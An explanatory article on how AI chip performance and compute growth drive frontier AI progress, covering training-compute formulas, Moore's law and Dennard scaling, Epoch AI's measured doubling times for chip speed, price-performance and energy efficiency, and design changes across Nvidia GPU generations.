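# How chip performance and compute growth drive progress in frontier AI

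## What compute is and how chips enter AI training

In AI, *compute* means the amount of arithmetic done to build or run a model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, do this arithmetic on specialised processors called AI chips or accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Researchers study compute partly because models trained with more of it have tended to perform better, and partly because chips are physical goods that analysts can count and governments can stop at a border. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Some of that growth comes from better chips, and the rest comes from using more chips at once and running them for longer.

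A faster chip affects AI through a series of steps. Companies connect thousands of chips into a cluster and use it for a training run that lasts weeks or months. A larger training run tends to produce a more capable model, and the price and supply of chips limit who can train one. The effect can weaken at any step, so a chip that is twice as fast does not make a model twice as good.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by a reinforcement-learning researcher, makes the classic argument for the importance of compute in AI progress. It reviews seventy years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper and methods that can use more of it overtake those that rely on human knowledge of the problem. The essay is an interpretation of history, and it doesn't estimate how much capability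 a given amount of compute produces.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in many small steps. The input numbers might encode the pixels of a picture or the words of a sentence. In the simplest kind of layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, which means the computer multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products. A layer with four inputs and eight outputs has 32 weights, so it needs 32 multiplications and about as many additions. The layer then applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this function, any number of stacked layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. The weights are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good.

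Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learn to predict the next token in a text. Nearly all of them are Transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A Transformer alternates ordinary layers with attention layers, which mix information from earlier tokens into the numbers that represent the current one. Attention layers also mostly compute weighted sums.

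The weights of a layer form a matrix, a rectangular grid of numbers. When the computer processes many tokens together, their lists of numbers form a second matrix, and the layer multiplies the two. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* explains how to count the operations this takes. If one matrix has M rows and K columns and the other has K rows and N columns, the product has M × N entries, each a sum of K products. The multiplication therefore takes M × N × K multiply-adds, or 2 × M × N × K operations if multiplications and additions are counted separately.

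Almost all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. In *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020), Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues analyzed the training of one layer of BERT, an early Google Transformer, and found that matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the operations.

### Why parallel chips suit the work

Each entry of a matrix product can be computed independently of the others, so a chip can compute thousands of them at once. A conventional processor, or CPU, uses much of its silicon to run varied instructions quickly. An AI chip is less versatile, which leaves room for a very large number of simple arithmetic units. Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developed from chips that computed the many pixels of an image in parallel.

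The A100, a GPU from 2020, has 108 multiprocessors and a clock that ticks 1.41 billion times a second, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*. Its peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 312 trillion operations a second, or 1,024 multiply-adds (two operations each) per multiprocessor per tick. Software divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and assigns them to the multiprocessors.

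Transformers fit this hardware better than the recurrent networks that came before them. A recurrent network processes text one token at a time, because each step needs the result of the previous one. During training, a Transformer processes all the tokens of a passage together. NVIDIA's *Linear/Fully-Connected Layers User's Guide* points out that this leads to large matrix products, which GPUs are good at.

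Chips fall short of their peak speed mainly because their arithmetic units sit idle when they have no numbers to work on. The V100, the A100's predecessor, can perform about 139 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. In an example from NVIDIA, a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 315 operations per byte when it processes 512 input lists in one batch, so arithmetic limits its speed. With a single input list, it needs about one operation per byte, and the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. The BERT measurements show the same problem in training. Matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the operations but took only 61% of the running time, and Ivanov and colleagues attributed the rest largely to moving data. Those figures are for 2020 software on V100s. Programmers have since found ways to fuse the small operations together,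 but no large training run comes close to the peak speed of its chips.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and the cost of training

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. Writers often confuse the two because "FLOPS" can stand for either. Some authors instead measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a full day, which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Chip makers count a multiply-add as two operations, but Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some measuring software counts it as one, so a reader who misses the difference can be off by a factor of two.

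*Training compute* is the total FLOP used to train the final version of a model, excluding failed runs and preliminary experiments. *Inference* is using the finished model to produce output.

For a Transformer, a short formula gives the training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the model sees it. The OpenAI paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate in fitting scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls with size, data and compute.

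The 6 is the sum of 2 FLOP per parameter per token for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. In the forward pass, the computer runs a stretch of text through the network, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The computer then compares the predictions with the actual text and, in the backward pass, works back through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would change the error. At every layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights, which the training software uses to adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs for the calculation at the preceding layer. Each of these is a matrix multiplication with as many operations as the forward one, as the matrix shapes in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) show, so the backward pass takes twice as many operations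 as the forward pass. Adjusting the weights adds very little, because it happens once per large batch of tokens. Epoch AI also measured the ratio of backward to forward operations on real networks and, after correcting counting errors in the software, judged 2:1 very likely.

The original 2017 Transformer is a good test of the 6ND formula. Epoch AI added up the model's operations layer by layer and multiplied by 300,000 training steps of 25,000 tokens each, which gave 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The model has about 210 million parameters, and using that number for N gives 9.5 × 10^18, more than a third too high. The estimate is too high because it counts the embedding, a table of some 60 million parameters that converts tokens into lists of numbers. Looking up a row in a table takes no arithmetic. With the remaining 150 million parameters, the formula gives 6.8 × 10^18, within 4% of the detailed count.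 Kaplan and colleagues also leave embeddings out of N in their estimate.

The formula also omits the compute that attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. In a Transformer of standard proportions, the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues imply that this adds a fraction n/(12d) to the total, where n is the length of the passage in tokens and d is how many numbers represent each token. The derivation in *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weight coding model, leads to the same fraction. If d is 8,192, the comparisons add only about 8% for passages of 8,192 tokens, but they roughly double the total for passages of 100,000 tokens.

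Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so N should count only these active parameters. A model's advertised size can therefore be a poor guide to how much compute its training used.

Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token, a third of what training uses per token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) starts from the same count.

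### From chips to a training run

The same total can be reached from the hardware side:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30–50% for large distributed runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its model database. Chips lose some of their peak speed waiting for memory and more waiting for data from other chips.

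Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s. NVIDIA lists the chip at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk. The figure assumes sparsity, a mode that skips some multiplications by zero in suitably prepared networks, and a footnote in the NVIDIA datasheet halves it for ordinary use. That leaves 989 trillion, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. Suppose the run achieves 40% utilisation and lasts 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds:

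100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

One H100 at the same utilisation would take almost 25,000 years. By the 6ND formula, this much compute could train a model with one trillion active parameters on about 50 trillion tokens.

Because the four factors multiply, doubling chip speed increases total compute as much as doubling the number of chips or the length of the run, provided utilisation stays the same. Analysts can therefore estimate how much of the growth in training compute comes from faster chips rather than from the other factors.

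Outsiders often have to guess at some of the factors. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where a developer has published the model's size and data, because a hardware estimate usually requires assuming a utilisation rate. When even the chips and the training time are guesses, it labels the estimate "speculative" and gives it a 90% confidence interval of about 31-fold in either direction. Its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's frontier model of 2023, is in this category. Errors of that size would make a comparison between two models unreliable, but they matter less for a trend across many models over many years, in which compute has grown by far more than the error.

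Companies own different kinds of chips, so comparing their clusters requires a common unit. The usual one is the *H100-equivalent*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it as a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100, both without sparsity, multiplied by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is the yardstick because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Like all peak figures, the unit leaves out differences in memory, networking and software, so two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents can get different amounts of work done.

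As a rough rule, halving the number of bits per number doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. An H100 therefore has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about 2 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers, and sparsity doubles each figure again in theory. Comparisons between chips therefore need figures for the same number format.

### Doubling times and yearly factors

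Some sources state growth as a doubling time and others as a yearly factor. If a quantity doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. Doubling every two years is therefore a yearly factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41, which is 41% growth. Conversely, a quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every log 2 / log g years. For g = 5, that is 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Other sources give growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, which is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly factor.

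| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 months | 5× | 0.70 | about 3,100× |
| 6 months | 4× | 0.60 | about 1,000× |
| 9 months | 2.5× | 0.40 | about 100× |
| 1 year | 2× | 0.30 | 32× |
| 1.7 years | 1.5× | 0.17 | about 7× |
| 2 years | 1.41× | 0.15 | about 5.7× |
| 2.5 years | 1.32× | 0.12 | 4× |

Yearly growth factors multiply in the same way as the quantities they describe. If training compute grows 5× a year and the speed of each chip grows 1.41× a year, then the product of the number of chips, the length of runs and utilisation must grow by 5 / 1.41, or about 3.5×, a year.

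## The two-year doubling: Moore's law and the measured record of AI chips

Moore's law is Intel cofounder Gordon Moore's forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every two years. A chip with twice as many components isn't necessarily twice as fast. For AI chips, measured doubling times range from about one and a half years to four, depending on whether one looks at speed, price, energy or memory.

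### What Moore predicted

In 1965 Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which hold many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Adding components lowers this cost at first, because they share the same silicon and package. Beyond some number, too many chips are defective, and the cost per component rises. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip.

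Moore observed that the number of components per chip had roughly doubled every year and saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years. He therefore forecast 65,000 components per chip by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this on a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964. He also expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth by 1970. Intel's *Press Kit* on the law also includes cost, describing a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

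The two-year version of Moore's law dates from a conference talk ten years after the original. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 into its causes. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines allowed about 32 times as many components in a given area. Together these account for a factor of 640, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore attributed the rest to clever circuit design, which reduced the area wasted on wiring and on insulation between components.

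Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer at the same pace. But the densest memory chips already had little area left to save, and he thought better design could contribute at most another factor of four. Without further gains from design, he expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. This roughly matches his own figures, in which larger chips and finer lines together gave a 640-fold increase over 16 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

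Many writers give the law as a doubling every 18 months. In Scientific American's 1997 interview *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore said, "I never said 18 months". Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore’s Law* traces the 18-month figure to Intel executive David House, who around 1975 applied it to computer performance. Performance could grow faster than the transistor count because the transistors were also getting faster. House was about right for personal computers. Our World in Data's *What is Moore’s Law?* puts the doubling time of their computing capacity at 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009.

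Moore told Scientific American that his law had become partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies believed they had to keep up with it to compete and spent what it took. In a history of the law, Mollick (2006) found that its actual performance did not justify the praise for its reliability. By 2024, transistors were approaching atomic scale and the number per chip no longer doubled every two years (Fortune, 2024).

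### Dennard scaling and its end

For about three decades, denser chips were also faster. Moore pointed out in 1965 that a smaller circuit can run at higher speed for the same power per unit of area, and he later told IEEE Spectrum (2015) that "by making things smaller, everything gets better". Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule behind this, known as Dennard scaling, in 1974.

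A transistor uses power mainly when it switches. The power is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is the capacitance (how much charge the transistor needs per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor k and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance then falls by k and V² falls by k², while the smaller transistor can switch k times as often:

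power per transistor: (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k²

The same area now holds k² times as many transistors, so the whole chip uses the same power as before and gives off no more heat. With k = 1.4, a typical step from one generation to the next, a chip gets twice as many transistors and a clock 1.4 times as fast. If all the extra transistors do useful work, it performs up to 2.8 times as many operations per second. At that rate, one step every two years doubles performance every 16 months, close to House's figure.

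The rule stopped working in the mid-2000s because voltages could not keep falling. Transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leakage grows exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which a transistor turns on. If the voltage stays fixed while the clock speeds up by k, each transistor uses as much power as before, but k² times as many share the same area. Heat per unit of area then doubles with every step of k = 1.4. Chip makers had no affordable way to remove that much heat, so they raised clock speeds only slightly after that. Transistor counts kept growing, but extra transistors now made a chip faster only if they could do more work in parallel.

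AI chips have developed entirely in this later period. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 and finds no significant trend in clock speed. The number of transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years, more slowly than Moore's two-year rate, while speed on 32-bit numbers doubled every 2.3 years. Speed grew faster than transistor counts because chip designs got more arithmetic out of each transistor, a gain that Moore's law doesn't describe.

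### What the measurements show

Epoch AI has published the most detailed measurements, in several studies that cover different chips and use different methods. The studies draw on overlapping data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

In an early study, Epoch AI merged two older datasets and fitted trends to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, most of which nobody used for AI. The 2023 study focused on chips that researchers had used for machine learning and also covered memory and energy. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) summarises Epoch AI's later data and gives longer-run rates, and Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a rate for energy efficiency alone. Two further studies cover the chips that developers used and bought. In one, Epoch AI estimated how fast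 the chips in frontier training runs improved, to explain the growth of training compute. In the other, it calculated what the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, to measure price-performance.

| Metric | Chips and period | Doubling time in years | Yearly factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip, 32-bit | AI chips, 2010–2023 | 2.3 (2.1–2.6) | 1.35× | Epoch AI, 2023 study |
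| Speed per chip, machine learning performance | AI chips since 2015 | about 1.5 | 1.6× | Epoch AI, 2026 overview |
| Speed per chip in frontier training runs | models after 2018 | 2.0 | 1.41× | Epoch AI, training-run study |
| Price-performance, 32-bit | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.5 (2.2–2.7) | 1.33× | Epoch AI, GPU study |
| Price-performance, 32-bit | AI chips, 2010–2023 | 2.1 (1.6–2.9) | 1.39× | Epoch AI, 2023 study |
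| Price-performance across generations | since the early 2010s | about 2.5 | 1.32× | Epoch AI, 2026 overview |
| Price-performance of the average purchase | chips sold 2023–2025 | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) | 1.49× | Epoch AI, purchase study |
| Energy efficiency, 32-bit | AI chips, 2010–2023 | 3.0 (2.7–3.3) | 1.26× | Epoch AI, 2023 study |
| Energy efficiency | leading GPUs and TPUs, to 2024 | about 2 | 1.40× | Epoch AI, 2024 energy analysis |
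| Memory capacity | AI chips, 2010–2023 | 4 (3–6) | 1.19× | Epoch AI, 2023 study |
| Memory bandwidth | AI chips, 2010–2023 | 4 (3–5) | 1.19× | Epoch AI, 2023 study |

The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, except the 95% interval for the study of 470 GPUs. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its main memory, has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed, so arithmetic units spend more time idle.

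The 2026 overview most likely mixes up the two entries for energy efficiency, combining a yearly rate from one analysis with a doubling time from the other. It puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year and also at a doubling every 2.7 years, but 40% a year is a doubling every 2.1 years, and 2.7 years corresponds to 29% a year. The 40% agrees with the 2024 analysis of leading GPUs and TPUs, in which Epoch AI equates it with a doubling every two years. The 2.7 years is the 2023 study's result for general GPUs on 32-bit numbers.

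Individual chips in Epoch AI's data fall between the two rates. The Epoch AI hardware dataset lists the A100 of 2020 at 400 watts, or 0.78 trillion FLOP/s per watt at its peak 16-bit speed. The H100 of 2022 reaches 1.4 trillion, 1.8 times as much after about two years. The overview's example is Nvidia's B200 of 2024, which does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100. These gains imply doubling times of about 2.3 and 2.5 years. Three chips from one company are too few to establish a trend, but a doubling every two to three years fits all of Epoch AI's published energy figures. All these figures are a chip's peak speed divided by its rated maximum power, so they only approximate its efficiency in a working data centre.

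### Why the doubling times differ

The largest source of disagreement is the number format. Early deep learning mostly used 32-bit numbers, and the oldest trends follow 32-bit speed because it has the longest record. Since 2017, AI chips have also had tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices, usually using numbers with fewer bits. In the 2023 study, chips ran about 8 times as fast on 16-bit numbers with tensor cores as on 32-bit numbers without them, and about 13 times as fast on 8-bit integers. For the H100, the factors were about 15 and 30. An eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress at the 32-bit rate, but a trend for 32-bit speed leaves it out. The rate of 1.6× a year since 2015 probably includes some of these gains, since 32-bit speed alone grew by about 1.35× a year.

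Epoch AI's estimates vary even apart from differences in number format. When it introduced its hardware database, it estimated that raw operations per second grew about 20% a year, well below the 35% in the 2023 study. At 20% a year, performance doubles every 3.8 years, and tensor cores and smaller formats provide further gains.

A mismatch in number formats can also exaggerate the improvement between two chips. According to the 2026 overview, the H100 cost six times as much as Nvidia's P100 of 2016 but did 17 times as much computation per dollar. Over six years, that is a doubling every 1.5 years. Multiplying the two figures makes the H100 about 100 times as fast, which is roughly the ratio of its speed on 8-bit numbers to the P100's speed on 16-bit numbers (about 21 trillion operations a second). If both speeds were measured on 16-bit numbers, the gain per dollar would be about half as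 large and the doubling time about two years.

The measured rate also depends on which chips are counted. Price-performance doubled every 2.5 years across all 470 GPUs, every 2.1 years for the 26 models that AI researchers commonly used, and every 2.95 years for the GPUs that offered the best value in each month. Epoch AI suspected that AI laboratories had gradually moved from mid-range GPUs to the best ones available. If so, their hardware improved faster than the technology did, and that improvement would slow once they were all buying the top models. The difference between the GPUs used in AI research and the rest could also be due to chance.

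The trend for frontier training runs also depends on when developers replace their chips. Epoch AI found that leading chip designs remained in use for frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after release. A training run may therefore use chips that are some way behind the newest ones.

Finally, every figure in the table uses peak speeds or other specifications from manufacturers' datasheets. Chips' performance on real work can improve by more than their peak speed suggests. In a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Jason Li estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak computing capacity therefore delivered about 1.8 times as much of this kind of work as a year earlier. This estimate covers running models, and training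 may not have sped up by the same amount.

### What a dollar buys

For anyone planning a large purchase, speed per dollar matters more than the speed of one chip. Epoch AI's older estimates come from dividing each chip model's speed by its release price and fitting a line through the results, so a chip that hardly anyone bought counts as much as a bestseller. The hardware dataset uses list prices, without bulk discounts or inflation adjustments, although the 2023 study adjusted for inflation in its own calculations.

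The newer study of chip purchases counts each chip by how much of it customers bought. For every quarter, Epoch AI added up the performance of all the chips sold and divided by all the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) / Σ (price of chip × units sold)

The study covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. It measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score in both formats, which removes most of the distortion from number formats. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second, or about 6 × 10^11 per dollar at the 2025 price of $26,000.

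Epoch AI converted spending into constant 2025 dollars and fitted an exponential curve to the 12 quarters. It found growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which gives a doubling time of 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, growth was 45% a year and the doubling time was about 1.9 years.

The growth was very uneven. The table below averages Epoch AI's figures for individual chips and shows the result for every second quarter, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

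| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | H100 and H200, share of spending | Blackwell (GB200 and GB300), share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q2 | 0.87 | 63% | 0% |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.89 | 86% | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 70% | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 51% | 20% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 14% | 60% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 1% | 79% |

Until mid-2024, most of the money went to the H100 and H200, and average performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year. Part of that gain came from a fall in the H100's price, from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Then Nvidia began to ship its Blackwell generation, which offered 1.7 to 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. As customers switched, the average rose by a factor of 2.4 in eighteen months. Epoch AI describes this phase as roughly a doubling per year.

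Three years of data contain only one complete change of generation. A study that ended in mid-2024 would have found almost no progress, and one that began then would have found a doubling time of little more than a year. The 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years reflects the scatter of the 12 quarters around the fitted curve and doesn't account for how the result would change over several generations. But a longer comparison supports the estimate. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar, after inflation, as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. That is also a doubling every 1.7 years over nine years, although it includes the large gain from tensor cores, which were introduced just after the P100.

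The price used in the calculation depends on the buyer. Nvidia sells its chips to other companies at a high profit margin, and Epoch AI uses the price those customers pay. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. At these prices, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 and 2.5 times as much as a GB300. An outside customer would probably pay more for the same chip, so some of this advantage comes from Nvidia's profit margin rather than better engineering. If spending moves from Nvidia to chips that companies design for themselves, measured price-performance will rise even if no chip gets faster.

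Trade policy also affects the average. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and accounted for about a tenth of all spending in the second quarter of 2024. By the end of 2025 it had dropped out of the sales figures. Excluding the H20 reduces the growth between those dates from a factor of 2.4 to about 2.2.

The study also covers only the price of the chip. Buyers pay separately for servers, networking, buildings and electricity, and rental prices can move quite differently from purchase prices.

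### Huang's law

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has claimed that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law predicts. The claim, known as Huang's law, has several versions. In its study of 470 GPUs, Epoch AI used what it considered Huang's original version, a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling every 1.08 years. It compared this rate with the record of 32-bit performance and judged the claim strongly overstated.

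That test is a little unfair to Huang, because 32-bit speed leaves out tensor cores, which are among Nvidia's most important improvements for AI. But his claim is too high even for the fastest trend in the table, 1.6× a year, which compounds to about 10-fold in five years.

Huang's law is most accurate for Nvidia's most powerful products. By the measure in the purchase study, the GB300 of 2025 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016. Huang's law moderately overstates this gain, predicting about 330 times over nine years. Performance actually doubled about every 1.2 years instead of every 1.08. The GB300 also costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after inflation, so performance per dollar rose only about 37-fold, far below the 330-fold figure.

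### When "every two years" is a fair summary

Small differences in doubling time become large over a decade:

- doubling every 1.7 years: about 59-fold growth in ten years
- doubling every 2.0 years: 32-fold
- doubling every 2.5 years: 16-fold

All three values are defensible for price-performance. Over ten years, a fixed budget would come to buy 59 times as much computing power at the fast rate, almost four times the increase at the slow rate. Over two years the difference matters little, because the increase is 2.3 times at the fast rate and 1.7 times at the slow one.

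A two-year doubling time describes the speed of chips in frontier training runs well, since it has grown by 1.41× a year. It is also a reasonable middle value for price-performance over several years. Epoch AI's early study rejected it as too optimistic and recommended 2.5 years, but two years is within the intervals of both later estimates, and purchases from 2023 to 2025 suggest a somewhat faster rate. Two years is slightly too fast for 32-bit speed and much too fast for memory, whose capacity and bandwidth double every four years and so grow less than sixfold in a decade.

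The summary is a poor guide to any single year, because buyers get most of the improvement when they move to a new generation of chips. Part of the past growth is also hard to repeat, because chip makers have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones since the mid-2010s, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. The trend of 1.6× a year probably benefited most from that change, so it is the riskiest in the table to extrapolate.

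## How each generation of AI chips becomes faster

A chip's peak speed depends on how many multiply-adds it completes per clock tick and how fast the clock ticks. Clock speeds have shown no significant trend in AI chips, so most of the improvement has come from doing more multiply-adds per tick. Designers achieve this by fitting more transistors into a package, building circuits that only multiply matrices, using fewer bits for each number and supplying more power. They also need faster memory and faster links between chips, because arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data.

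The table compares six generations of Nvidia's main data-centre chip. Except in the last row, speeds are peak figures for 16-bit numbers without sparsity, in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Year | Process | Peak 16-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 21 | 16 GB | 0.73 TB/s | 300 W |
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 125 | 16–32 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 300 W |
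| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 312 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 400 W |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm | 989 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | 700 W |
| B200 | 2024 | 4 nm | about 2,500 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,000 W |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | 2× Blackwell per tensor core, at 8 and 4 bits | 288 GB | about 22 TB/s | 2,300 W |

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, lists the B200 at 10,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024). That figure appears to include sparsity, as his figures for the A100 and H100 do. Halving it once for sparsity and again for the longer number format gives the 2,500 in the table. Rubin's speed, memory size and bandwidth come from *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its power figure comes from Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*.

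At 16-bit precision, the B200 is almost 120 times as fast as the P100. Speed rose sixfold in the year between the P100 and the V100, the first of these chips with tensor cores. It rose another 20-fold over the next seven years, from the V100 to the B200, which also has them.

Advertised speeds rise faster than speeds at a fixed number format because Nvidia usually advertises each chip's speed in the shortest format the chip supports. In Dally's chart, performance increases fivefold from the H100 to the B200, but the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers. The shorter format accounts for a factor of two, which leaves a gain of 2.5 times at a fixed format.

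### More silicon and more power

Smaller transistors leave room for more arithmetic units in the same area. They also use less energy each time they switch because they move less charge. This saving matters because voltages have barely fallen since Dennard scaling ended, so heat limits how many transistors can work at once. Process names such as "5 nm" no longer match the size of any part of a transistor, and the ratio of the numbers in two names doesn't give the gain in density.

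Chips have also grown larger. The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only a limited area at a time, which caps the size of a single piece, or die. For the B200, Nvidia joined two maximum-size dies in one package. According to Dally, the connection between them carries 10 TB/s, more than the chip's memory can supply, and software can treat the pair as one GPU. The second die accounts for most of the B200's advantage over the H100, since each die is only about 1.25 times as fast at the same number format. Ibarra and colleagues report that Feynman, the architecture Nvidia plans after Rubin, will stack dies on top of one another.

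More silicon needs more power, and a higher power limit lets a chip keep more transistors switching even if the transistors themselves are no better. According to Dally, the speed of Nvidia's chips rose 5,000-fold over twelve years but their efficiency rose only 1,250-fold, which implies that power per chip rose about fourfold. It has continued to rise since then, with Rubin drawing 2,300 watts, compared with 1,400 for the GB300, the 2025 version of Blackwell. A data centre with a fixed electricity supply can run fewer of these higher-power chips, which offsets part of the gain in speed per chip.

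### Circuits that only multiply matrices

For every instruction, a programmable chip spends energy fetching it, decoding it and collecting the numbers before doing any arithmetic. In the Hot Chips conference slides *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) put this overhead at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an old 45 nm process. A 16-bit multiply-add took 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead used 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

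Tensor cores spread the overhead of one instruction across a small matrix product. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, the block size of the first tensor cores, takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiply-adds. At 31.5 picojoules each, 64 separate instructions use about 2,000 picojoules. By Dally's figures, a matrix instruction uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead. If that instruction covers one 4 × 4 product, the energy falls by a factor of about 14. Because heat limits how much power a chip can use, designers can use the saved energy to run more arithmetic units.

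Google's TPUs apply a similar idea on a larger scale with systolic arrays, which are grids of multiply-add units that pass numbers to their neighbours every clock cycle. The chip reads each number from memory once and uses it many times as the number moves across the grid.

Later tensor cores work on larger blocks. Ibarra and colleagues explain that Rubin's doubled rate at 8 and 4 bits comes partly from doubling one dimension of the block, so that a matrix product takes half as many ticks. But specialised circuits speed up only the work they were built for. Attention layers also compute exponentials, which tensor cores can't do, and faster tensor cores would spend more time idle while other circuits compute them. Nvidia therefore also doubled the rate of 16-bit exponentials in Rubin.

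### Fewer bits per number

Computers store a fraction in three parts. In the common 16-bit format, one bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent that sets the scale, and ten hold the digits. A shorter format has a narrower range or coarser steps, but the circuits that process it are much smaller. To multiply two numbers, a circuit must combine every digit of one with every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits.

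Dally's figures for a 45 nm process show how large the savings are:

| Multiplier | Energy per multiplication | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 3.7 pJ | 7,700 µm² |
| 16-bit floating point | 1.1 pJ | 1,640 µm² |
| 8-bit integer | 0.2 pJ | 282 µm² |

Going from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers makes the multiplier almost five times smaller. The whole chip gains less because adders, wiring and memory don't shrink as much, so Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the bits only doubles the speed. Shorter numbers also use less memory and bandwidth.

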